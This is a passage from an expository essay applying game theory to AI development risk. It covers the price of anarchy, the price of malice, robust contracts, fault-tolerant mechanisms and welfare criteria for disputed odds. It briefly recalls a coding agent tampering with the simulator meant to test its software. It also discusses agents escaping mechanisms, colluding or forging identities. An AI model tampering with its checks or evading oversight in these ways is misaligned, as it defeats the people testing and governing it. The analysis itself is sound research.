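For example, traffic games with straight-line delays and a finite number of drivers are smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so their price of anarchy is at most 5/2. This bound is higher than 4/3 because each driver is now big enough to slow the others down.

Only step 2 uses equilibrium, and it considers just one switch for each player. Learning programs with vanishing regret satisfy the same condition on average, since in the long run no fixed action, including the player's part in s\*, would have done noticeably better. Step 3 works in every round because smoothness covers all outcomes. The average total cost therefore approaches the same bound, even if play never settles down. The bound also loosens gradually as play moves away from equilibrium. If no driver's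 cost is more than 10% above what it could get by switching, the limit rises from 2.5 to about 2.9.

This improves on a bare existence theorem, and it suits AI agents, which often learn in this way. But the guarantee applies to a long-run average, so it assumes that play continues for a long time. In the two-developer game, ruin could well end play within a few dozen rounds of joint speed, leaving no later rounds to bring the average cost back down.

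Smoothness also requires a limit on how much players can harm one another. In Roughgarden's example of a game without such a limit, players build links in a network, and everyone's cost is infinite if the network becomes disconnected. One player's change of strategy might disconnect it, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the inequality. Other methods give useful bounds for Nash equilibria in games like this, but those bounds generally don't extend to learning players. A race in which one firm's haste can ruin everyone has the same problem if the loss from ruin is unlimited.

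### Worst equilibrium, average luck

The worst case in these theorems covers every equilibrium of every game in a class, such as all road networks where delay rises linearly with traffic. When outcomes are partly random, the analyst averages over them before looking for the worst equilibrium, so the worst case is not the worst outcome that chance could produce.

The game that Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou studied shows the difference. Suppose ten users each send one unit of traffic over one of ten identical links. With coordination, each user would have its own link. But all ten choosing links at random is also an equilibrium. Each user then expects a load of 1.9 on its link, counting its own traffic, and the expected load on the busiest link is about 2.7. The chance that all ten users pick the same link, giving it a load of 10, is one in a billion.

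Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou scored outcomes by the busiest link, a more cautious measure than the average user's delay. They proved that with m links, any user's expected cost in equilibrium is at most 2 − 1/m times the optimum, but the ratio for the busiest link grows without limit as m increases, roughly as log m/log log m. Czumaj and Vöcking (2002), in *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria*, found that this ratio can grow slightly faster if the links have different speeds. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether any fixed guarantee exists. Even the busiest-link measure is an expected value, so a one-in-a-billion pile-up contributes almost nothing to it.

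The price of anarchy may be too pessimistic. *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* (2026) cites earlier findings that in many problems, every agent in the worst equilibrium could switch to its part in the best outcome without becoming worse off. Agents may rarely reach such a fragile equilibrium in ordinary play. Agents designed for the best possible guarantee may also do worse in favourable conditions.

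### The ratio in the two-developer game

In a single round of version A, the price of anarchy is 20/13.64, or about 1.47. The excess over 1 reflects a real waste that both developers would like to avoid.

Adding 100 to every payoff, including the payoff from ruin, changes neither the developers' choices nor the chance of ruin, and joint caution is still better by 6.36. But the ratio falls to 220/213.64, or about 1.03. Utility has no natural zero, so an analyst can make almost any game look efficient by adding a large enough constant to every payoff.

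*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper on traffic control, proposes measuring each person's gain from a fixed starting point, the value below which they would withdraw from the system. Suppose each developer in version A would leave the industry if it expected less than 5. The ratio of gains is then (20 − 10)/(13.64 − 10), or about 2.7, and adding 100 to every value, including the value of leaving, doesn't change it. This approach is sensible for drivers who can stay at home, but it is harder to apply to people who can't withdraw from the risk of extinction.

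The ratio also fails when a total can be negative. Roughgarden requires a nonnegative objective, and *Distributed control and game design* (2019) assumes the best total is positive. Increasing the loss from ruin in version A shows why such conditions matter. For any loss up to 486, joint speed remains the only equilibrium, and joint caution always gives a total of 20.

| Each developer's loss from ruin | Total under joint speed | Best total divided by equilibrium total |
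|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.64 | 1.47 |
| 400 | 1.64 | 12.2 |
| 440 | 0.04 | 500 |
| 460 | −0.76 | −26.3 |
| 480 | −1.56 | −12.8 |

As ruin gets worse, the ratio rises sharply, jumps to a large negative number and then moves back towards zero. Adding a constant could make all the totals positive again, but the ratio would then depend on the size of the constant. Subtracting one total from the other, instead of dividing, avoids both problems.

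Neither method helps with version B. Joint speed is the only equilibrium in a single round and also has the highest total, so the ratio is 1, the best possible value, and the difference is 0. The chance of ruin is still 2% a round. If the analyst includes the ten outsiders in the total, the ratio rises to 120/99.48, or about 1.21. The price of anarchy therefore omits anything the analyst left out of the total, and a guarantee about the worst equilibrium doesn't correct the omission.

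### Malicious players

Selfish players cause harm only as a side effect of pursuing their own interests. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) adds players who want to do damage. It defines the price of malice as the cost of the worst equilibrium with a given number of malicious players, relative to the cost of the worst equilibrium without them.

The example is a virus spreading through a grid of computers. Each owner either pays 1 for protection or risks a loss of L from infection. The virus starts at a random computer and infects every unprotected computer it can reach through other unprotected ones. In equilibrium, selfish owners leave clusters of up to n/L unprotected computers, where n is the number of computers. Malicious owners falsely claim to have protection, so their computers can connect clusters that appear separate.

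With 10,000 computers and an infection cost of 100, an ordinary cluster has at most 100 machines. Ten well-placed malicious machines can join eleven clusters into one of 1,110. The virus is about eleven times as likely to start in this cluster as in an ordinary one, and if it does, it infects about eleven times as many machines. The extra damage therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of malicious machines. Once there are enough to connect all the clusters, a single infection can reach every unprotected computer.

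Moscibroda and colleagues point out that a system can have a low price of anarchy and a high price of malice, or the reverse. The two problems also need different remedies, because taxes and payments have no effect on someone who doesn't care about incentives. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008) presents a related model in which each player is malicious with some probability, so nobody knows whom to guard against.

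This work comes closer to modeling catastrophe because it allows for an adversary and for damage that spreads. But it still averages over where the virus starts, and the results depend on what a malicious player can do in the model. In version A, a malicious developer can do nothing worse than choose speed, which a selfish developer would choose anyway. Its rival expects 6.82 in both cases, so malice appears to do no additional harm.

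### Cautious players

When selfish owners know about the malicious computers and plan for the worst, more of them buy protection. Moscibroda and colleagues find that this "Fear Factor" can leave the group better off than if there were no malicious computers.

Georgios Piliouras, Evdokia Nikolova and Jeff Shamma studied caution more directly in 2013. *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games* (2017) describes their model, in which the users of each road line up in a random order and drivers are delayed only by those ahead of them. Risk-neutral drivers consider their average delay, while the most cautious assume they will be last.

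Suppose that ten drivers choose between a road that always takes 6.5 minutes and one where each driver's delay in minutes equals their place in the queue. Risk-neutral drivers all join the queue, because their average delay is then 5.5 minutes, and their delays total 55 minutes. Cautious drivers stop joining once six are in the queue, because a seventh could face a delay of 7 minutes. Their delays total 21 minutes in the queue and 26 on the other road, and the sum of 47 is the lowest possible. Caution therefore reduces the ratio of the total delay to the lowest possible total from 1.17 to 1.

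Caution works so well here because the delay of the last driver in the queue equals the total delay that one more driver causes. A driver who prepares for the worst therefore also accounts for the harm to others, without meaning to. *Uncertainty in Multi-Commodity Routing Networks* (2017) finds a similar effect in another traffic model, where cautious users lower the worst-case ratio, to 1.24 in one case, and incautious users raise it.

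The effect doesn't carry over to version B. Suppose that each developer uses maximin, taking its rival's choice as given. Caution is then the better reply to a cautious rival. Against a fast rival, the two choices tie, because ruin is possible either way. Joint caution therefore becomes an equilibrium alongside joint speed. The price of anarchy rises from 1 to 1.07, a worse score, because the developers might now choose joint caution, which has the lower expected total (20 instead of 21.48).

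### Scoring something other than the total

The price of anarchy can be defined for other objectives, such as the worst-off player's payoff or the chance of survival. *GT-HarmBench* compares three objectives: the sum of payoffs, the payoff of the worse-off player and the product of the payoffs. The same outcome is usually best under all three, so the paper mainly reports results for the sum. In a single round of version B, joint speed is best under all three. But if the ten outsiders are counted, the worst-off person's expected payoff is 7.8 under joint speed and 10 under joint caution, a ratio of 1.28.

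Scoring survival over 50 rounds gives a ratio of 100% to 36%, or about 2.7, in both versions of the game. Of these objectives, only this one responds directly to ruin. But the same risk can look trivial or unlimited, depending on whether the analyst scores the chance of survival or the chance of ruin. In a single round, the chance of survival is 100% at best and 98% in equilibrium, so the ratio is 1.02. The ratio for ruin is 2% divided by zero, which is infinite.

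Roughgarden's extension to learning players doesn't automatically apply to survival either. His argument connects the group's total cost to the costs that individual players try to reduce. A developer may have no regret about its own earnings and still be part of a group with poor odds of survival.

### Measurements among AI agents

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to auctions in which AI agents bid to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the prompt and collects a reward based on the answer's quality. An agent may bid less than the job is worth to it in the hope of a bigger profit, so the most suitable agent can lose.

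In general, any equilibrium of such an auction achieves at least 63% of the best total. Trivedi and colleagues prove that competition raises this guarantee. If a second agent always values the job at half the average top value or more, the guarantee is 82%. If 16 agents reach 90% of the average top value at least 90% of the time, it is 84%.

In simulations using data on how well different language models answer prompts, the auctions often lost much less welfare than the general limit allows and remained highly efficient even in adversarial equilibria. This is good evidence that a simple auction can assign work efficiently among similar models. However, the bidders were simulated strategic players, not language models choosing their own bids. The analysis also leaves out externalities, so the measured efficiency would be the same even if the winning agent's answer helped somebody cause a disaster.

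Language models don't always play as the theory assumes. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested them in a game of sharing network capacity and a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. The agents tended to cooperate instead of converging to a Nash equilibrium when they had several rounds and a prompt that didn't frame the game as zero-sum. The result depended on the prompt and the model. Cooperation is not always good, since firms that cooperate in a Cournot game produce less and charge customers more.

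*Agent-based Modeling* (2026) defines a price of anarchy for groups that mix language models with conventional cost-minimising agents, in a game about how opinions spread. It treats whatever a language model does as that agent's equilibrium strategy. This makes the ratio possible to calculate, but the ratio then describes how particular models behave instead of bounding the efficiency lost to selfish behaviour.

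*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) measures total reward, not the price of anarchy, in three kinds of game. In one of them, agents harvest a shared resource such as a forest, and a single round in which everyone takes too much permanently destroys a full stock. The total reward reflects this loss if the game continues for many rounds after the forest is gone, but if the game stopped after the first round, the total would include only a large harvest.

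## What robust mechanism design guarantees

The price of anarchy measures how much selfish players lose under a given set of rules. Mechanism design changes the rules, for example with a tax or an auction, but the textbook version requires the designer to know a lot. The tax that made both developers cautious in an earlier example worked because the government knew the chance of ruin and the harm to outsiders. Robust mechanism design requires less knowledge. The designer states what might be true of the players' beliefs, information or available actions, and looks for rules that perform well enough in every case in that set, though the guarantee doesn't cover cases outside it.

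Gabriel Carroll's survey of the field, *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (2018), presents robust models as a complement to the usual Bayesian ones, in which the designer assigns a probability to each possibility. Robust models should appeal to anyone who agrees with Weitzman that the evidence can't establish the odds of extreme losses. Most of them use a kind of maximin to deal with the designer's own ignorance.

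### Rules that work whatever the players believe

Bergemann and Morris (2005) objected in *Robust mechanism design* that the theory of their time assumed too much common knowledge. A typical auction model supposed that all the bidders agreed on how likely a rival was to have each possible valuation, and that the auctioneer knew these probabilities too.

A stricter standard asks for an "ex post" equilibrium, in which each player would still be content with their action after learning everyone else's private information. For example, in a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to them can do no better than bid that amount, whatever they think of their rivals. Bergemann and Morris show that a rule that works for all possible beliefs must meet this stricter standard if the planner wants one particular outcome in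 each situation, or if payments between players are unrestricted. The rule doesn't have to meet it in some other cases, including some where the payments must balance.

In version B of the two-developer game, the earlier payment of slightly more than 7.78 for caution works whatever a developer believes about its rival. A payment of 6 works only if the developer thinks its rival is at least 61% likely to be cautious. But the larger payment can fail if the payoffs change. If joint speed earned each developer 20 instead of 13 when nothing went wrong, a developer with a fast rival would gain 14.64 from speed and turn the payment down.

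*Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (2025) extends the idea to players who may learn information the designer meant to keep private. It looks for rules under which a player's expected payoff depends on their own preferences but not on what has leaked to them. AI agents that can read one another's messages or code would make such leaks common.

### A contract that works whatever the agent can do

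For AI systems, not knowing what the agent can do is the more worrying kind of ignorance. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who hires an agent and knows only some of the actions the agent can take. The principal sees only the output and bases the agent's pay on it. Both care about average amounts of money, and neither output nor pay can be negative. The principal judges each contract by the average profit it would bring if the agent's unknown options were as bad as possible for the principal.

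Suppose the agent has one known action, which costs 25 in effort and produces an expected output of 100. The principal offers the agent half of the output.

1. The known action would give the agent 50 − 25 = 25 on average.
2. Extra options can't make the agent worse off, so whatever the agent chooses must also be worth at least 25 to it.
3. Effort never has a negative cost, so the agent's expected pay must be at least 25.
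4. The principal keeps one unit of output for every unit of pay, so the principal also expects at least 25.

The principal can't be sure of more than this, because the agent might have a free action that yields slightly more than 50 on average. The agent would prefer it to the known action, and the principal would get about 25 instead of the 50 the known action would have brought.

If the agent's share is α, the same steps guarantee the principal

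(1 − α)/α × (100α − 25).

The guarantee is highest when α is one half. A share of one third or three quarters guarantees only 16.7. A principal who knew that the agent had no other options would offer just over a quarter and keep almost 75, but that contract guarantees almost nothing.

Other kinds of contract do no better. Suppose the known action always yields 100, and the principal offers a bonus of 50 for any output of at least 50. The agent again gets 25 from the known action. But an agent with a free way of producing exactly 50 slightly more than half the time would prefer that, and the bonus would then use up the whole output. Carroll proves that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one, in which pay is a fixed share of output. (The theorem covers fixed contracts. A principal who chooses at random between two linear contracts can do somewhat better.)

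This result doesn't require the principal to assign probabilities to the unknown actions. It also offers one explanation for why simple profit shares are so common.

### The gamble that breaks the contract

Now give the agent an action that costs it nothing and has two possible results. With probability 0.9 the output is 200. With probability 0.1 it is −10,000, perhaps because the agent has wrecked something valuable. Pay still can't fall below zero. Under the half-share contract, the agent expects 0.9 × 100 = 90 from the gamble and 25 from the known action, so it gambles. The principal expects

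0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −910.

The fourth step fails because the principal still keeps one unit for every unit of pay when things go well, but bears the whole loss when they go badly. Carroll's theorem still holds within its model, which excludes negative output, but its guarantee depends heavily on harm being bounded.

One solution is to make the agent share losses. If it had to pay half of the 10,000, its expected payoff from the gamble would be 90 − 500 = −410, and it would refuse. But an AI system owns nothing, and a developer can lose no more than its assets, so the most that anyone could be made to pay may be far smaller than the harm.

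The other repair keeps pay at or above zero and includes the disaster in the model. If output can't fall below −L, the principal can pay the agent a share of the amount by which output exceeds −L, so that a disaster reduces the agent's pay. Carroll's theorem then applies again, and with the same known action as before, the best guarantee is 125 − 10√(100 + L).

| Largest possible loss, L | Pay for the known action under the best contract | Principal's guaranteed expected profit |
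|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 50 | 61 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 71 | −16 |
| 10,000 | 502 | −880 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | −9,875 |

With a possible loss of 10,000, the principal pays the agent about 502 for work that yields 100, which is enough to make the agent turn down the gamble above. But the agent might still accept a free action with a 4% chance of the full loss and no output otherwise, so the guarantee is −880. The guarantee falls without limit as L rises, and a principal who can decline to hire the agent should do so once the possible loss exceeds about 56.

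The guarantee also covers only the principal's average payoff, even when no action can cause a loss. Under the original half-share contract, the agent may choose a free action that yields 1,000 slightly more than 5% of the time and nothing otherwise. The principal still expects 25, but gets nothing in about 95% of cases. As with the price of anarchy, the "worst case" refers to the worst set of options, not the worst random outcome.

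### Tolerating faulty players

Some economists and computer scientists have come closer to the problem of catastrophe by asking what happens when a few players don't respond to incentives. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, borrows the idea from computer networks that keep working when some of their processors fail. He assumes that up to k of n players may be faulty, that nobody knows which ones, and that they may do anything. They could be careless, confused, or malicious like the attackers in the work on the price of malice.

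A set of strategies for n players is a k-fault-tolerant equilibrium if each player's action is best for them whatever any k of the others do, as long as the rest follow their strategies. When k is zero, this is a Nash equilibrium. When k is n − 1, each player's action must be best no matter what the others do.

Even when every player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, one faulty player can spoil the result. In a second-price auction, honest bidding is such a strategy, but a single faulty bidder who bids too much can still take the item from the person who values it most. Eliaz therefore also requires that the outcome remain one the designer wants even if up to k players depart from the equilibrium.

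He shows that this is possible for many goals if there are at least three players and k is less than n/2 − 1. With five players, one can be faulty. In the mechanism he uses for the proof, each player announces everybody's preferences, an outcome and a whole number.

- If at least four of the five agree on the preferences and on a suitable outcome, that outcome goes ahead.
- If exactly three agree, the other two can replace the outcome by jointly naming a different one, but only if neither of them would gain from the change according to the preferences that the three announced.
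- In any other case, the player who named the highest number chooses the outcome.

The second rule lets a minority expose a lie by the majority but not profit from lying itself. A single player can't invoke this rule, since that player might be the faulty one. The third rule makes disagreement unstable, because each player would want to name a higher number than the rest.

This protection makes the outcome less responsive to individuals. For example, Eliaz's proof doesn't cover the rule "allow every outcome that somebody ranks first", because one person's change of mind can alter the result. The mechanism may also have ordinary Nash equilibria with bad outcomes. Eliaz argues that these are fragile, since each player would have to guess correctly what the others believe about the faulty players, but he admits that this is open to criticism. The players must also know one another's preferences,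 which is a demanding requirement for strangers.

Faulty players can include people who want something the mechanism doesn't offer. Eliaz mentions Israeli Arab voters who preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon but stayed home to punish Barak. An AI system that pursues a goal its designers never thought of would also count.

### Coalitions and bystanders

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) criticises Nash equilibrium for neglecting coalitions and faulty behaviour. The slides of a talk with the same title illustrate the difference with a bargaining game. If everyone stays, each person gets 2. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and if anyone leaves, those who stay get nothing. No coalition of any size can gain by leaving, but one person who leaves for no good reason causes everyone who stays to get nothing.

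Computer scientists use two conditions, resilience and immunity. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating together. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) defines an equilibrium as t-immune if no group of up to t players can make anyone else worse off by deviating. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium is t-immune and remains resilient to coalitions of up to k players whatever any t other players do. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) notes that a Nash equilibrium is the case where k is 1 and t is 0, and that Eliaz's definition of equilibrium does not require immunity. His players respond as well as they can to faulty players, who may still hurt them.

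However, according to the slides, games generally have no k-resilient equilibrium when k is above 1. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, found an important exception in secret sharing, where several parties each hold a piece of a secret and must combine their pieces to recover it. Resilient equilibria exist there if everyone would rather learn the secret than not.

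Much of this work concerns whether players can do without a trusted mediator, who would collect their private information and tell each of them what to do. Suppose there are n players, of whom up to k may collude and up to t may be faulty. If a robust equilibrium exists with a mediator, the players can reproduce it by exchanging messages among themselves when n is more than 3(k + t). Eleven players could cope with a total of three who collude or are faulty. *Computer Science and Game Theory*, a survey by Halpern, explains that with fewer players they may need a punishment that leaves every player worse off than in equilibrium. With cryptography and limits on the players' computing power, they can come close to the mediator's result if n is more than k + 3t, which would allow four colluders and two faulty players out of eleven. Otherwise, even cryptography and punishment aren't generally enough.

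Immunity is the condition closest to the ordinary idea of safety, but it compares payoffs with those in the equilibrium and doesn't measure how dangerous the equilibrium is. In version B, joint speed counts as robust because it is 1-immune, despite its 2% chance of ruin every round. If one developer unexpectedly slows down, the other's expected payoff rises from 10.74 to 14.84. Joint caution carries no risk but isn't 1-immune, because a developer's payoff falls from 10 to 2.96 if its rival speeds up.

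### Keeping deviations acceptable

In *Safe implementation* (Gavan and Penta, 2025), the designer specifies a set of target outcomes and a wider set of acceptable ones for each state of the world. The players know the state, but the designer doesn't. A mechanism is safe against k deviators if every equilibrium leads to a target outcome and the outcome stays acceptable when up to k players depart from the equilibrium. With n players, where n is at least three, such a mechanism exists for any k below n/2 if the target and acceptable outcomes jointly meet certain conditions.

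A designer often gets people to tell the truth by threatening them with a bad outcome. Safety requirements restrict which threats the designer can use, and those restrictions may depend on the information the designer is trying to get.

In one example, a competition authority oversees three firms. It wants to keep the status quo if demand in the third market is low and open the markets to competition if demand is medium or high. When demand is high, the firms would like to coordinate on keeping the status quo, and the authority can prevent this only by threatening to let the third firm go bankrupt. But if one firm makes a mistake when demand is low, the same rules might bankrupt the third firm, which is unacceptable in that state. The authority therefore has to give up the threat and accept the status quo when demand is high, which means less competition.

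Perfect safety, where only the target outcome is acceptable in each state, is even more restrictive. It requires that no single player can change the outcome by deviating. But then nobody has a reason to deviate in any other state either, so the same messages are an equilibrium there too. The mechanism must therefore choose the same outcome in every state, which means it can't respond to information.

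When people divide two private goods and their preferences vary in a regular way, a mechanism can achieve almost any goal if deviations are tolerated, even if they must stay arbitrarily close to the target. In other settings, even modest goals are impossible. Gavan and Penta consider the requirement that no one ever gets their least preferred outcome. No mechanism can guarantee this if people might rank the outcomes in any order and there are at least as many people as outcomes, because each outcome might then be someone's worst.

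| Approach | What it protects | Deviators it can tolerate | With 11 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-tolerant implementation | The outcome stays one the designer wants | Fewer than n/2 − 1 | 4 |
| Safe implementation | The outcome stays acceptable | Fewer than n/2 | 5 |
| Robust equilibrium without a mediator | Coalitions can't gain and faulty players can't hurt others | Fewer than n/3, counting both kinds | 3 |

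The theorems behind these numbers have further conditions, so eleven players won't always be enough. Eliaz states that any goal his method can achieve is also achievable in ordinary Nash equilibrium, but Gavan and Penta say this isn't always true, because his stricter definition of equilibrium can make it easier to eliminate bad equilibria.

### When the players are powerful AI agents

A designer could apply Gavan and Penta's framework to catastrophe by calling every outcome except ruin acceptable, but their model makes ruin too easy to prevent. A mechanism is a rule that assigns an outcome to each combination of messages, so a designer who never wants ruin can exclude it from the possible outcomes, and no number of deviators can then bring it about. A regulator with complete control over how fast two developers work could prevent ruin in the same way.

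The main difficulty is that powerful agents can act outside the mechanism. If the developers can ignore the regulator, its rules no longer determine the outcome, and the developers are playing a larger game that the designer didn't choose. The same problem affects the limits on how many agents can deviate. A mechanism can tolerate a large minority of deviators because it can disregard what they say, but that doesn't help once one of them has shut down a power grid. In version B, a single fast developer is enough to create a 1% chance of ruin.

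The designer also has to know the set of outcomes. Carroll's principal doesn't know the agent's actions but does know the lowest possible output, and the guarantee in the example depended heavily on that figure. In the earlier energy-grid example, the coding agent tampered with the simulator meant to test its software. A designer who hadn't thought of this couldn't have classified that outcome as acceptable or unacceptable.

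Copying undermines the assumption that only a few players will fail. Suppose each of eleven agents has a 10% chance of misbehaving, and the mechanism stays safe if at most five do. If they fail independently, the chance that six or more misbehave is about 0.03%. If they are copies of one model and fail together because of the same hidden flaw, the chance is 10%. An agent that can invent identities can exceed the mechanism's limit even if all the others behave well. By adding nine false players to the eleven real ones, it would control ten of the twenty. Collusion is less of a problem in theory because resilience allows for it, but only if the designer can put a limit on the size of the coalition.

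Tests on AI agents have so far mostly assumed enforcement. *GT-HarmBench* tests five classical mechanisms, including contracts with penalties and payments between players, on six models in 1,535 scenarios. It adds each mechanism as text in the prompt, so a model reads that a penalty applies. Each mechanism comes in four styles of wording, such as formal or heavily moral. Varying the wording is a good way to find out whether models respond to the stated incentives or to the tone, which has no role in the theory. But a model in these tests has no opportunity to evade the penalty.

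*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a mechanism for governing deployed AI agents, with more emphasis on enforcement. Before each period of deployment, the organisation that runs the agent puts money in escrow. Stakeholders contribute funds and receive securities that pay out according to the result. A proposal can pass only if it meets a safety condition. If it passes, the agent gets a licence with a fixed budget of authority. At the end of the period, the system verifies the outcome and settles any claims for harm. The budget can never exceed a ceiling certified in advance, and stakeholders can't raise that ceiling by contributing more money. In the paper, this limit is part of the definition of a valid mechanism, so designers can't trade it off against other aims.

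A ceiling of this kind addresses the weak point in Carroll's contract. If it made losses above 50 impossible, the principal could hire the agent and still be sure of a small expected profit. With the disaster ruled out, profit shares could provide the ordinary incentives. But somebody has to know how much authority is too much, and the agent has to be unable to get more by other means. Settling claims afterwards also helps little if the harm far exceeds the escrow.

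## When parties agree to a gamble because they disagree about the risk

Economists usually treat a deal as an improvement if everyone involved accepts it. The firms in the two-developer game and the race models described earlier agree on the odds. But firms that disagree about the odds can all accept a gamble that no single set of odds would justify.

Suppose two developers can either be cautious and earn 8 each, or race. The winner of the race gets 20 and the loser gets −30. Each developer believes it has an 80% chance of winning, so each expects 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10 from racing and prefers to race.

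These beliefs can't both be right, because the two chances of winning can't add up to 160%. If p is the probability that the first developer wins, its expected payoff is 50p − 30 and its rival's is 20 − 50p.

| Chance that the first developer wins | First developer expects | Second developer expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the first developer's belief) | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| 50% | −5 | −5 | −10 |
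| 20% (the second developer's belief) | −20 | 10 | −10 |

The developers' combined payoff from the race is −10 whatever the odds, compared with 16 under caution. The first developer does better in the race only if p is above 76%, and the second only if p is below 24%. Both prefer the race, so it is a Pareto improvement in the usual sense, but they prefer it only because they use different values of p.

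### Spurious unanimity

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) objects to counting this kind of agreement. He calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-modernising neighbour. Some think the traditional way of life is backward and expect the bridge to end it. Others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. They agree on the bridge only because they disagree about both its effects and the value of the traditional way of life.

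Mongin argues that a preference alone gives an outside observer no reason to act. Under the Pareto principle, the observer has to rely on the reasons of the people concerned, and has no way to choose between those reasons if they conflict. Spurious unanimity therefore doesn't oblige anyone to approve the race. It doesn't show that the race is bad either, so the case against the race comes from the payoffs.

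None of this requires the parties to be foolish, since Mongin assumes that they are all rational maximisers of expected utility. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates his idea with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. (Private information can also cause wars, even between sides that reason alike.)

One repair could be to respect unanimous preferences only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values. Mongin considers this, but finds that even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose that 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Someone who drew a white ball will think the other person probably didn't, so the number of white balls drawn is probably one, which is odd. If both people report that the number is probably odd, a listener can work out that both drew white, so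 the number is actually two, which is even.

Two AI developers could make the same mistake. Suppose each has privately found a fault in its own system, and disaster will follow only if both systems are faulty. Each might think disaster unlikely, but anyone who knew about both faults would expect it. In the urn example, the problem disappears once the two people hear each other's answers and reconsider.

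### Which agreements should count

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, found that Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes shared probabilities, doesn't extend to people with different beliefs. If society must maximise expected utility and also accept every unanimous preference, one person's beliefs or values generally have to prevail over everyone else's.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, avoid this result by applying the Pareto principle to fewer choices. They describe two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six. Gilboa and colleagues claim that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, but they don't claim that the duel is wrong.

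Their condition covers only options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that the condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities and its utility function is a weighted sum of their utility functions.

The condition doesn't apply directly to the race, because the developers disagree about who will win, but society can still compare the race with caution using the weighted sums. If it gives equal weight to both developers' beliefs and interests, it puts p at 50% and prefers caution by 16 to −10. With nonnegative weights, it would prefer the race only if it adopted beliefs close to one developer's and gave that developer's interests at least 93% of the weight.

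*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that this condition has the weakness shown in the urn example. It can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled their private information.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that allows for some disagreement about the odds. A change passes if it meets two conditions:

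1. Everyone affected prefers the change, given their own beliefs.
2. There is some single belief that, if everyone affected held it, would lead them all to prefer the change.

The race meets condition 1 but not condition 2, since p can't be both above 76% and below 24%. A business deal can meet both conditions even if the parties disagree. In one of the paper's examples, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of earning $10 million but doesn't want to risk $1 million of her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he is willing to invest the $1 million for half the profit. Either person's belief would justify the deal for both of them, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

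A regulator could apply condition 2 without knowing what the parties believe, as long as it knew what they stood to gain or lose. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler imagine a regulator asking the parties to a large financial trade to name one belief under which every party would benefit. They think the case for such rules is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money.

The test has a loophole because nobody has to hold the shared belief. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler admit that a bad gamble can pass if someone adds a possible outcome of "eternal bliss" for everyone. For example, the developers could claim that the race might lead to an abundance worth 100 to each. If they were otherwise equally likely to win, a 13% chance of abundance would make the race worth 8.65 to each, just above the 8 from caution. The race would then pass the test, even if both developers privately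 thought abundance impossible. Since many people expect great wealth from AI, a regulator would have to decide which of these expectations to take seriously.

### Judging the gamble under every belief

A race that fails the no-betting test isn't necessarily worse than caution under that test, because the developers still prefer to race. In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) propose a criterion that ignores what each party prefers under its own beliefs. They treat every weighted average of the parties' beliefs as reasonable. They call one option "belief-neutral superior" to another if its expected total welfare is at least as high under every reasonable belief, and higher under at least one.

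In the race, the reasonable values of p range from 20% to 80%. For every p in this range, caution gives a total of 16 and the race gives −10, so caution is belief-neutral superior.

By the same reasoning, a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about whether a pillow had a natural filling was a bad one. Each was 90% sure of being right and staked $100. They could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would have to replace it for $50. Each expected to gain $35. But whoever was right, the bet would only move $100 from one man to the other and destroy the pillow.

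Brunnermeier and colleagues also define a criterion that avoids weighing one person's welfare against another's. An option is belief-neutral Pareto inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative Pareto dominates it. The alternative may differ from one belief to another.

If the developers can pay each other, the race is inefficient in this sense. For example, at the first developer's 80% odds, the race is worth 10 to that developer and −20 to its rival. With caution and a payment of 5 from the rival, the first developer would get 13 and the rival 3. If they can't make payments, this version doesn't determine whether the race is inefficient, because at those odds the first developer would lose by giving up the race.

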